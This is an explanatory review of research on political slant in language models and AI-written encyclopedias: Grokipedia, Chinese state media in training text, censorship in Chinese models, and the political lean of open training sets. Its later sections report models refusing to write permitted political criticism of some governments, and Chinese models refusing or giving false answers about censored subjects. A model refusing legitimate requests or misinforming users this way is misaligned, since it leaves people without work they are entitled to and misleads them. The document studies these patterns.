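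Some of Wikipedia's slant is non-partisan. Kalla and Aronow (2015), in *Editorial Bias in Crowd-Sourced Political Information*, added true statements to US senators' pages, choosing at random whether each was positive or negative. They found that Wikipedia's editing favours positive information.

Correcting a left-wing slant in Wikipedia could explain the constant push to the right in Koch and Posztos's formula, and perhaps why Republicans' biographies move more than Democrats'. It doesn't explain why the biographies of the most liberal Democrats move left. The LLM judges also rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia, whereas a successful correction should have made it more neutral.

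Wikipedia also has a way of reducing slant that Grokipedia lacks. In a later study, which Koch and Posztos cite, Greenstein and Zhu found that Wikipedia articles with more revisions are less biased. This is plausibly because editors with different politics remove one another's loaded wording. On Grokipedia, readers can only suggest changes, and Grok decides whether to accept them. By early 2026 Grok was also making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). A model that reviews its own work may well leave its own slant in place, which would explain why a slant persists but not its direction.

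### Musk's politics, the sources or the subject's supporters

Some entries resemble Musk's opinions. Triedman and Mantzarlis note that the article on Keir Starmer, then the British prime minister, repeats criticism Musk had made of his record as a prosecutor. But a few examples cannot show that Musk's views shaped the encyclopedia as a whole.

Koch and Posztos tested one version of this explanation. Musk's political committee, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 in the races of 27 Republicans in their sample. These candidates' biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similar races where it did not spend money. The difference of 0.016 is not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.039 to 0.072). Musk's candidates could still get an extra rightward shift, but it is unlikely to be more than about half the shift for other Republicans.

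The result makes it less likely that anyone adjusted Grokipedia to help particular candidates. It provides little evidence about whether xAI made the encyclopedia friendlier to conservatives in general, because that would benefit both groups equally. Koch and Posztos add that Grok did not edit the funded candidates' articles more often during the campaign, but it had stopped editing altogether for much of 2026.

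The choice of sources is another possible cause. Grokipedia's sources and its text both differ most from Wikipedia's in the rewritten articles, and both are further right on average. Grok might write a more conservative article because it found conservative sources, but it might also search for sources that support what it has already written. A phrase like "longstanding pro-life advocate" also doesn't require a conservative source, since any profile of DeWine would mention his opposition to abortion.

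Koch and Posztos suggest a third possibility, that Grok writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. This would explain the stretching without Grok favouring any party. It also fits the judges' finding that Grokipedia is more favourable than Wikipedia to the average politician.

The idea that Grokipedia writes in a supporter's voice fits Democrats less well. Such a voice should make their biographies sound more liberal, but the conservative probability rose as much as the liberal one. The judges found Grokipedia less favourable to politicians from socially liberal parties, and its introduction to the Democratic congresswoman Pramila Jayapal mentions the backlash to her calling Israel a "racist state". Grok seems to write about Republicans roughly as their supporters would, and about many Democrats as a mixture of supporters and critics would.

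Language models don't generally seem to make text more right-leaning. When Trhlik and Stenetorp had nine models write news articles from summaries, the articles were on average further left than the human versions. Raters in Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study also perceived xAI's chatbot models as left-leaning, more so than any other company's except OpenAI's. Any rightward lean in Grokipedia is therefore more likely to come from something specific to it, such as its sources or xAI's instructions to Grok, although these studies tested news articles and chatbot answers, not encyclopedia entries. Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving Grok and several other models the same sources and neutral instructions, having them write the same biographies, and measuring the political lean of each biography.

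## Chinese state media in training data

The strongest published evidence that language models acquire slant from their training text concerns Chinese state media. This slant is towards a government rather than the left or the right. It is easier to trace than the slant of left- and right-leaning English text because many Chinese newspapers print the same official scripts.

*State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight et al., Nature, May 2026) reports six studies. Two look for state media in training text, one trains a model on it, and three look for signs of its influence in commercial models. The researchers concede that no single study is decisive, but argue that influence through training text best explains all six results together.

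### State phrases in training text

The Chinese government directs newspapers to publish articles it has scripted. Waight and colleagues used 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier work had traced to such scripts. They added 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of China's leader, Xi Jinping. They call both kinds "state-coordinated media".

The first study searched for this material in CulturaX, an open training set made from web pages, which has about 189 million documents in Chinese. A document counted as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with a state article. The measure was cosine similarity. If no sequence occurs twice in the same text, the formula is

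similarity = shared sequences / √(sequences in text A × sequences in text B)

For example, a state article with 400 sequences and a web page with 900 have a similarity of 0.2 if they share 120. The researchers set the cut-off at 0.2. Two assistants read a sample of pairs just above it. One judged that in 86% of the pairs, one text had copied the other or both had copied a common source. The other assistant put the figure at 95%.

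About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched. The rate was much higher for documents that mention Chinese leaders or political institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. Documents about football or the weather matched at close to the overall rate.

Most matching documents share only some passages with a state article, so the 1.64% figure doesn't measure how much of the text is propaganda. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website, so a developer who excluded the state's own sites would miss most of the copied text.

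The researchers also point out that there were 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia. That comparison is a little unfair because it counts copied passages on any website but only Wikipedia's own pages. When they searched for copied Wikipedia text in the same way, the ratio fell to 12.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers picked the 1,000 twenty-word phrases that best distinguished state media from other Chinese web pages. They gave each model the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. The models completed from 3% to almost 10% of the phrases, at least as many as for a similar set of phrases from ordinary web pages.

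Official language is formulaic, so the models might have guessed the endings. To check, the researchers looked up the same openings in 9.5 million Chinese documents. Only 6% of the state openings had a single possible ending, compared with 44% of the ordinary ones, so the state phrases should have been harder to guess. The models had therefore almost certainly seen them in training. But the result doesn't show how much state media the training data contained, because the researchers chose the phrases that a model would be most likely to memorise.

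### Training a small model on state news

A model can memorise a slogan without adopting its point of view. The third study therefore changed the training text and measured what happened to the answers. It used Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta whose original training data contained very little Chinese. The experiment had five steps:

1. Continue the pretraining of three copies of the model, each on a different collection of Chinese text.
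2. Save each copy after every 6,400 training examples, up to 64,000.
3. Tune every saved version, and the original model, on the same 6,706 mostly English instructions, so that they can answer questions.
4. Ask each version 144 questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and political system.
5. Have GPT-4o compare each answer with the original model's answer and pick the one more favourable to China.

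Every version had the same instruction tuning, so tuning can't explain any difference between them. The three collections were included to rule out other explanations.

| Training text | How the researchers chose it | What the comparison with scripted news tests |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | Articles that follow a government script | – |
| Unscripted news | Other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic, year and length | Whether any Chinese news on similar subjects would have the same effect |
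| Random web text | CulturaX documents with little or no overlap with state media, matched by length | Whether any Chinese text would have the same effect |

After training on only 6,400 examples of scripted news, the model's new answer was more favourable to China than its original one almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. All three collections, each of 41,517 documents, made the model more favourable to China, and scripted news had the largest effect. Chinese text in general therefore accounts for part of the shift, but scripted news has an additional effect beyond that of other Chinese news on similar subjects.

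The answers to one question, "Is China an autocracy?", illustrate the difference.

| Version | Answer, in summary |
|---|---|
| Original model | Yes, power is concentrated in the central government |
| Random web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted news | No, China is a socialist state with a hybrid political system |
| Scripted news | No, China is a democracy, and its socialist system reflects "people's democracy" |

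The versions differed less clearly on some questions. When asked whether local elections in China are fair, even the original model answered that they are "to a certain extent". The version trained on random web text called them fair and wrongly added that China has a multi-party system.

The scripted and unscripted articles were also matched fairly loosely, on topics as broad as "business and finance" or "local politics", so the scripted articles may still have covered more flattering events. The unscripted articles came from state-controlled media too, so the gap between the two kinds of news reflects only part of the effect of state control.

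Even so, this is causal evidence. The researchers varied only the text each copy was trained on, so the text must have produced the differences between the copies. They got similar results with Llama 3.1 8B, another small model.

The 80% figure is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Claude, however. Llama 2 was trained on so little Chinese text that a few thousand examples could supply much of what it learned about Chinese politics in that language. Large commercial models are trained on far more, including criticism of the government. The state news also came last in pretraining, which probably increased its effect. Commercial developers do much more alignment tuning, and even in this experiment the effect shrank when the researchers translated the tuning instructions into Chinese. Finally, 80% is the share of answers that became more favourable, counting slight changes of tone the same as complete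 reversals.

### The same question in Chinese and in English

Training on Chinese state media affected Llama's answers most in Chinese. The effect was smaller in English and in Japanese and Korean, which share some characters with Chinese. If commercial models have learned from state media, they should likewise be more favourable to China when asked in Chinese.

In the fourth study, GPT-3.5 answered the same political questions in both languages. The researchers translated the answers so that each pair was in one language, and nine assistants chose the more favourable answer without knowing which language each was originally written in. They chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on other questions.

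That second average combines questions about other countries where the answer in Chinese was clearly more favourable with others where it was clearly less so. Language therefore also affected answers about other countries, but not in a consistent direction.

A language model rated the Chinese answer about China more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, all in their 2024 versions. The researchers have since repeated the memorisation test and both language comparisons on newer models and posted the results on the paper's companion website.

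People may write more warmly about their own country without any state direction. The Llama experiment suggests that this happens to some extent, since random Chinese web text also made the model more favourable to China. But random web text isn't free of state influence, because censors have removed criticism from the Chinese internet for decades. Several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese than in English. National pride doesn't explain that well, but Chinese state media could, since it often defends both governments.

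The fifth study used questions that real people had asked, with 822 prompts that mention Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The models were again more favourable in Chinese. In a small sample of WildChat conversations about Chinese politics, about 30% of users wanted information or an opinion. About half wanted a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a work document, so any slant would reach text that people present as their own.

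### Thirty-seven countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of their national language's speakers, such as Turkey, Vietnam and Sweden. The country's own media probably supplies much of the text about its politics in that language. Two GPT models and two Claude models answered 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, once in the national language and once in English. Another model judged which answer was more favourable.

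The less press freedom a country had, the more often the answer in its own language was the more favourable one. For the countries with the most press freedom, the answer in the national language was about as favourable or slightly less so.

This is a correlation across 37 countries, and several other things could produce it. The researchers tested some of them.

| Rival explanation | Test | Result |
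|---|---|---|
| Some languages make any government sound better | Ask about the United States and China in the same languages | Mostly no such pattern, but languages of countries with little press freedom were somewhat warmer towards China |
| Answers in English are unusually harsh on unfree countries | Use Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language | The pattern held, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese |
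| The press freedom index is unreliable | Use five measures of censorship and media freedom from another dataset | Similar results, weaker for a government's technical ability to censor |
| The pattern depends on the type of question | Separate questions about countries, institutions and leaders | Much weaker for leaders, especially for Claude |

The researchers attribute the weak result for leaders to Claude's reluctance to judge individual politicians.

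Swedish answers about Sweden are no more favourable than English ones, which rules out the simple objection that people everywhere write more warmly about their own country in their own language. However, patriotism may itself be stronger in countries with little press freedom, for reasons other than state media, and that objection is harder to answer.

Another possibility is that models write blander answers in languages they know less well, such as Turkmen or Tajik. A bland answer about a repressive government would be more favourable than a well-informed critical one in English. The researchers reduced this problem by excluding languages that GPT-4o translated poorly. But blandness would also make answers about China more favourable in the languages models know less well, and the researchers did find somewhat more favourable answers there.

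A smaller study in the paper's supplement supports the general mechanism without involving propaganda. The researchers asked models in 56 languages at what age children should receive various vaccines. Many answers followed the American schedule. When a country's schedule differed, models were more likely to give that country's recommendation if most speakers of the language lived there. An official body that publishes most of the text on a subject in one language can apparently influence a model's answers without trying.

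### Control of the developer

A government can also influence a model through the company that makes it. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require models to uphold "core socialist values". Companies must pass a security assessment before releasing a model to the public, and must prevent it from producing illegal content.

In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu looked for the effects by asking nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each one in 100 separate conversations. Many questions concerned protests, dissidents and other subjects that Chinese censors suppress.

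| Model | Developer's country | Refusals to questions in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60% |
| DeepSeek | China | 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five GPT and Llama models | United States | 0% to 2.8% |

The models sometimes gave false answers instead of refusing. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. The evidence that Chinese models differ from American ones is less clear for accuracy than for refusals. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate for BaiChuan and ChatGLM was 8.32%, within the American models' range of 6% to 10%.

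Pan and Xu considered whether Chinese training text could explain the refusals. If it did, the Chinese models should refuse much less often in English. They did refuse somewhat less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That gap narrowed on 30 less sensitive questions, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply worse at answering.

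This second test does less to rule out training text as an explanation than to rule out technical ability. Censors remove sensitive subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on it would also have most trouble with those subjects. But a model that lacks information usually makes something up, and a habit of apologising and declining is more likely to come from tuning. ChatGLM refused least often, and its tested version came out before the rules took effect. That fits the regulatory explanation, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and Pan and Xu stress that their study doesn't establish a cause.

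Counting refusals misses slant in the answers a model gives. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl and colleagues had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people in up to six languages. Each model then rated, in a new conversation, how positive its own description was on a five-point scale. This method doesn't require a model to state a political opinion, but the scores reflect both how the model writes and how it judges writing.

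Both the language and the developer's region affected the models' answers. Buyl and colleagues compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The American models were more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the Chinese models were mostly more positive about Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This comparison can't separate the effect of language from that of the developer's region, because both differed.

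Comparing two Chinese models is more informative. When both answered in Chinese, Alibaba's model was relatively favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's to people associated with central planning. Both companies have to follow the same rules and can draw on the same Chinese internet, so their own choices probably explain some of the difference. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu made its model for the domestic market, while Alibaba wanted to compete internationally. However, the companies' choices could include which text to train on, and the study did not try to identify causes.

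### Separating the two routes

Training text and control of the developer lead to different predictions, some of which researchers have tested.

| Test | Prediction if training text is the cause | Prediction if the developer is the cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask an American model about China in Chinese and in English | More favourable in Chinese | No difference | More favourable in Chinese |
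| Ask a Chinese and an American model about China in English | Small difference | The Chinese model is more favourable | DeepSeek-R1 was much more favourable than GPT-4o |
| Test a Chinese model before alignment tuning | Already favourable to China | Close to neutral | The base version of Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral |
| Remove state media from the pretraining text and train a large model again | Less favourable | No change | Too expensive for academic researchers |

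Waight and colleagues found DeepSeek's answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of their prompts, in both Chinese and English. GPT-4o was also the judge, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The Qwen result comes from Bladon and Bent, whose test may miss a base model's preferences.

Training text and developers probably both influence how models write about China, but in different cases. Chinese regulators have no authority over OpenAI or Anthropic, so training text better explains why those companies' models are more favorable to China when they write in Chinese. The developer's influence better explains refusals by Chinese models and DeepSeek's answers in English.

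The two routes can also combine. The Chinese rules cover training data as well as answers, and regulators have reported that BaiChuan stopped using "questionable data sources". A Chinese base model that favoured the government might therefore have learned the slant from text its developer selected to comply with the law.

An experiment with four versions of one open model could separate the effect of state media in the training data from the effect of the developer's tuning. Researchers would continue the model's pretraining with or without state media, then tune each version with or without example answers that follow the Chinese rules. If state media still made a difference in the versions tuned on those answers, the tuning would not have fully overridden its effect. The example answers would have to be in both Chinese and English, because tuning in one language may not carry over fully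 to the other.

### State media from 136 countries

The 37-country comparison used press freedom as a proxy for what the training text contained. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead searched FineWeb, a large open training set, for pages from state media websites and found 118 million articles in 114 languages. Their definition of state media includes editorially independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, but they record separately whether the state controls what an outlet publishes.

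Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, all state media together fell from 0.36% of English pages to 0.19%, so controlled outlets went from about 0.14% of all English pages to only about 0.18%. Their share of state media pages has risen sharply since 2024, mainly because independent publishers began to block the crawlers that collect training text. These figures apply each outlet's 2025 classification to every year. With the 2022 classification, controlled outlets' share of state media pages rises from 33% to 82%.

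State media is much more prominent in some smaller languages.

| Language | State media's share of all pages | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian (Nynorsk) | 7.7% | 0% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |

The classification also counts the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, as controlled since 2025, so a controlled outlet in Uyghur isn't necessarily Chinese.

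For Chinese, Li and colleagues found a share of only 0.2%, far below the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX. Li and colleagues counted pages on state media's own websites, whereas Waight and colleagues counted copied passages on any website. Only 12% of the pages with copied passages came from known government or news sites, and 12% of 1.64% is about 0.2%, which matches the figure from Li and colleagues. The agreement is partly luck, since the studies used different training sets and lists of websites, but it suggests that counting by website greatly underestimates how far state text spreads.

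State media can also reach a model after training, when a chatbot searches the web. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea. They gave each model some state media articles, which can describe the same event differently. One Russian article said that Crimea "rejoined Russia", while a Ukrainian one said that Russia "annexed" it. The model then had to choose which country the territory belongs to, and the researchers compared its answers in the languages of the rival claimants.

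One of their measures compares a model's agreement with Wikipedia in the language of the country that controls the territory with its agreement in the other claimants' languages. If the model agrees on 80% of questions in the controlling country's language and 40% in the others, the relative difference is 100%. This difference exceeded 100% for two of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, when they were given only English-language state media from the country whose language the question was in. Articles in that country's own language had less effect. State media in English may be more partisan because it addresses foreigners, or models may be more easily persuaded in English. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

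Combining articles from all the claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but it did not make them more accurate, as measured by agreement with Wikipedia. Retrieving state media lowered that agreement in 8 of 16 settings and raised it in 2. Retrieving Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8, but this measure clearly favors Wikipedia as a source.

The settings differed only in the retrieved articles, so the articles must have changed the answers. The cause is clearer here than in the audits of commercial models, but the four models tested here are all old, and newer ones may be less influenced by a partisan source.

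### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board, a body of outside experts that reviews decisions about content on Meta's platforms, studied political criticism in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). The study drew headlines in July 2026 such as Euronews' *AI chatbots more likely to criticise Western leaders than authoritarian ones* (2026).

The Board put seven requests to ten models from six companies, including DeepSeek, and collected 13,524 responses. The requests were about leaders and institutions in five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). "Western" is a poor label for the second group because it includes Japan and Taiwan.

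The headline result covers two of the seven requests, one for a protest flyer criticising a leader or institution and one for a satirical limerick. The models refused 14% of these requests for permissive places and 34% for restrictive ones. Associated Press' *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) gives the example of Claude, which made pamphlets against Donald Trump and King Charles III but declined to make them against the king of Thailand or China's leader.

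When the Board asked the models for opinions, it found no significant difference in refusals. The answers did not show a preference for autocrats, although a reader of the headline could easily conclude that they did. The models were more likely to recommend supporting permissive governments. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, but usually because of the danger to the protester.

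The design also makes the cause hard to identify. The thousands of responses cover only ten places, which differ in much more than their laws, so one or two unusual countries could strongly affect the average. All the requests were in English and came from Australia, which makes Chinese-language state media an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out the influence of English text about these laws, or of tuning that teaches models to avoid legal and physical risks. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy when it refused to write a flyer, but the Oversight Board warns that such explanations are not reliable evidence of why a model refused. The Board says it can't determine the cause.

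Concern for the user's safety more plausibly explains a refusal to write a protest flyer than a refusal to write a limerick. Researchers could test this explanation by adding to the prompt that the user lives in Australia and will publish the text only there. If the models then criticised the king of Thailand as readily as King Charles, concern for the user's safety would explain the refusals better than deference to the Thai government.

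## Political content in open training sets and in the models trained on them

Researchers can find scripted Chinese news in training text by looking for copied passages, but to identify left-leaning or right-leaning writing, someone has to read the documents and judge them. This is possible only for the few models whose developers publish the training text. Researchers can then measure the politics of the text and of the model with the same method.

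Ceron and colleagues did this for Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI, Falcon 2 from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Pythia from the research group EleutherAI. Unlike many open models, these three don't share large parts of their training data. Such overlap would make any agreement between them unsurprising.

### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Olmo 3's main pretraining set is too large to classify in full. The researchers drew 500,000 documents from it and 200,000 from each of the other sets, except the preference data, which they processed whole. They used reservoir sampling, which needs only one pass through the data. For a sample of 200,000, the program keeps the first 200,000 documents. It then adds each later document with probability 200,000/i, where i is the document's position in the set, and removes a random one from the sample to make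 room. Every document therefore has the same chance of being in the final sample. The researchers left out collections of code and mathematics and discarded text that wasn't in English.

Two language models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4, were prompted to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral based on partisan vocabulary, agreement with American party positions, and one-sided coverage. If only one model labelled a document neutral, the other model's label was used. If one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, Gemma's was used. Most documents labelled neutral have nothing to do with politics, such as a Python exercise or a hotel description.

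| Training set | Used for | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, midtraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Example answers | Olmo 3, fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
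| Preference pairs | Olmo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

Only about one document in 20 in the pretraining sets takes a political side, and about one in 40 in the tuning sets. The high ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents in the example answers is therefore a little misleading. Per 1,000 documents, the example answers include 23 that lean left and 4 that lean right, compared with 38 and 22 in Dolma 3. The example answers include fewer left-leaning documents than Dolma 3, and their ratio is higher because they include very few right-leaning ones.

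Some of the left-leaning examples may be safety training data. Two of the most common topics in the political part of this set have keywords such as "stereotypes", "harmful" and "respect", and one also has "user" and "assistant". The texts in these topics are probably examples of how a chatbot should respond to offensive requests. A refusal to repeat a stereotype could easily get a left-leaning label even if its author had no political purpose.

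Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also tend to cover different topics. Left-leaning ones are more often about minorities, renewable energy and affordable housing, and right-leaning ones about taxation, Christianity, guns and abortion law. So a ratio of 2 doesn't mean that a model is trained on two left-wing arguments for every right-wing one on each issue.

### Errors in the counts

Ceron and colleagues tested their classifier on 2,923 American news articles that people had already labelled. It found 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones. When it did label an article as left-leaning it was correct 83% of the time, and for right-leaning labels the figure was 80%. If it made the same errors on Dolma 3, the corrected ratio would be

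1.77 × (0.83 / 0.59) / (0.80 / 0.75) ≈ 2.3

So the published ratios may be too low, but error rates from news articles don't apply directly to web text. About 39% of the test articles were neutral, compared with about 94% of Dolma 3. If the classifier wrongly labeled 1% of Dolma 3's neutral documents as political, those errors would make up about a sixth of all the documents it labeled political. The classifier did better in a second test, on documents from Olmo's own training data, but that test included no neutral documents, so it can't detect this kind of error.

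Like other LLM judges, the classifiers may also share the slant they are supposed to measure. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, found that party names influenced how models judged political statements. People in an earlier version of the experiment were influenced only by the names of extreme parties, whereas the models were also influenced by the names of centre-left and centre-right parties. Ceron and colleagues' prompt could add to the problem, since it lists "estate tax", the tax's ordinary name, as a left-leaning term. On the labelled news articles, though, the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning text, which would make the training sets look less left-leaning than they are.

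To avoid relying on classifiers, the researchers also looked at which news outlets the documents came from. They considered 94 popular American outlets, calling one left-leaning if people had labelled more of its articles left than right. Left-leaning outlets supplied 84.6% of the documents from these 94 outlets in Dolma 3, 79.9% in Dolmino 3 and 85.9% in RefinedWeb.

This supports the direction of the skew but is weak evidence of its size. By the researchers' rule, 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) are left-leaning, so the result is close to what equal contributions from every outlet would produce. The rule would also count an outlet as left-leaning if it had three left-leaning articles, two right-leaning ones and 95 neutral ones. The check may not be fully independent, because Ceron and colleagues write that they restricted it to documents the classifier had already marked as left or right, though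 they also write that they calculated the shares over all documents.

A different way of sorting websites shows a more even split between left and right. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check to examine FineWeb, another large open training set. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases, the share of text from hyperpartisan right-wing sources rose from 19.3% to 24.8%, and the share from hyperpartisan left-wing sources rose from 18.9% to 22.4%. These are presumably shares of text from rated sites, since only about 5% of comparable web text is political.

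The two results could both be accurate. Left-leaning text may come mostly from mainstream newspapers and from pages that aren't news, which a count of hyperpartisan sites would leave out. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that 58% of politically neutral outlets block OpenAI's crawler, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning outlets and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. Blocking therefore can't explain why training sets lean left, and if anything it should push newer ones to the right.

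### From documents to the models' answers

To compare the training sets with the models, Ceron and colleagues needed a score that works for both. They chose eight policy issues and had GPT-5.4 mini decide whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. The stance of a training set on an issue is

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

where S is the number of supporting documents and O the number of opposing ones. The score runs from −1 to +1 and leaves out documents that take no position. In RefinedWeb, for example, 839 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 217 opposed it, which gives 622 / 1,056 = 0.59. The published counts for RefinedWeb give these scores:

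| Issue | Side that usually supports it | Supporting | Opposing | Stance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental protection | Left | 839 | 217 | +0.59 |
| Liberal society | Left | 2,044 | 641 | +0.52 |
| Social welfare | Left | 658 | 310 | +0.36 |
| Open foreign policy | Left | 475 | 307 | +0.21 |
| Restrictive migration policy | Right | 234 | 280 | −0.09 |
| Law and order | Right | 705 | 919 | −0.13 |
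| Restrictive financial policy | Right | 287 | 689 | −0.41 |
| Liberal economic policy | Right | 397 | 1,153 | −0.49 |

"Liberal society" covers civil rights and the protection of minorities, and "liberal economic policy" means free markets and deregulation. RefinedWeb leans left on all eight issues, though only barely on migration. Some scores are less reliable than others. Two people who labelled the same 200 documents agreed closely about environmental protection (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) but much less about restrictive financial policy (0.48).

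The models' scores are based on their answers to 239 statements from European online voting guides. Agreeing that childcare should be free at least three days a week, for example, counts as support for social welfare. The researchers wrote six versions of each statement, including a negated and a reversed one, combined these with 12 instructions and sampled 30 answers to each combination, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. The test still has the weaknesses of forced-choice tests, but a model can't get a strong score by agreeing with everything or by reacting to one wording.

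Most of the models' output supported the four left-wing policies and opposed the right-wing ones, except on law and order, where it leaned little either way. The exception was Pythia, whose output slightly favoured restricting migration. Ceron and colleagues then calculated the correlation between each model's eight scores and those of its training data.

| Model | Training set | Correlation | 95% interval |
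|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base | Dolma 3 | 0.92 | 0.62 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, base | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 | 0.59 to 0.98 |
| Olmo 3, after fine-tuning | Example answers | 0.96 | 0.80 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, after preference training | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Olmo 3, final version | Preference pairs | 0.93 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 | 0.46 to 0.98 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 | −0.09 to 0.93 |

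The average is 0.88, but five of the seven figures come from versions of one model.

### What eight issues can show

The intervals are wide because each correlation rests on only eight pairs of numbers. The usual way to calculate such an interval is to convert the correlation r into

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

and to add and subtract 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of pairs. With eight issues, this margin is 0.88. For Pythia, z is 0.79, so the interval runs from −0.09 to 1.67. Converted back, that is a correlation anywhere from −0.09 to 0.93, which matches the published interval. Pythia's answers could be almost unrelated to its training text or could follow it very closely. Pythia also gave many invalid answers, so the low figure may say more about the test than about the model.

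Olmo 3's correlation rises from 0.91 before fine-tuning to 0.96 after, but with eight issues a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The choice of issues is a bigger problem, because the left usually supports four of them and opposes the other four. Any left-leaning collection of text will therefore tend to have four positive scores and four negative ones, and so will any left-leaning model, whether or not it was trained on that text. A hypothetical model that scored exactly +0.5 on every left-wing policy and −0.5 on every right-wing one would have a correlation of 0.91 with the RefinedWeb scores above, despite having no particular connection to RefinedWeb. Falcon 2, which was trained on RefinedWeb, reaches 0.88.

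The four pretraining sets also correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model would probably match another model's data about as well as its own. The high correlations between these models and their data show that both lean the same way, but they are weak evidence that a model's opinions follow its own training text issue by issue.

Reversing the scores on the four right-wing policies would give a stricter test. All eight numbers would then measure how far left the text or the model is, and the correlation would be high only if the model leaned furthest left on the same issues as its data. The results offer slight evidence of such a match, since law and order has the weakest stance in most of the training sets and in most of the models.

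### Supreme Court cases and the C4 corpus

In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied 32 US Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rights and the death penalty. An earlier survey had asked Americans whether they agreed with the ruling in each case. The researchers searched five open training sets for documents about each case and had Llama 3 70B rate how strongly each document supported the ruling. They also asked eight models the survey questions, 30 times per case.

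Two tuned versions of an earlier Olmo model had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their training set. These correlations are lower than those for Olmo 3 but in some ways more informative, because they are based on 32 cases, which reduces the margin in the formula above from 0.88 to 0.36. The Olmo models' answers also did not correlate significantly with those of Democrats in the survey, so a general preference for the left can't easily explain the match with Dolma.

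Xu and colleagues also tested whether each model matched its training data significantly better than it matched people. They used the Williams test, which accounts for both correlations involving the same model's answers. The difference was significant for both Olmo versions but not for Llama 3 70B, which had a correlation of 0.53 with RedPajama, a stand-in for its unpublished training data, and 0.48 with Democrats.

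Still, a model's answers can also match data other than its own training set. GPT-4o's answers correlated with Dolma and two similar sets, although OpenAI doesn't say what it trained GPT-4o on. Perhaps most large web collections contain similar material about these cases. The survey questions are also partly about law. One asks whether the First Amendment prevents states from banning religious gatherings during a pandemic, and a model might answer by recalling the ruling, which many of the documents report. If so, the correlation would partly reflect legal knowledge rather than political opinion.

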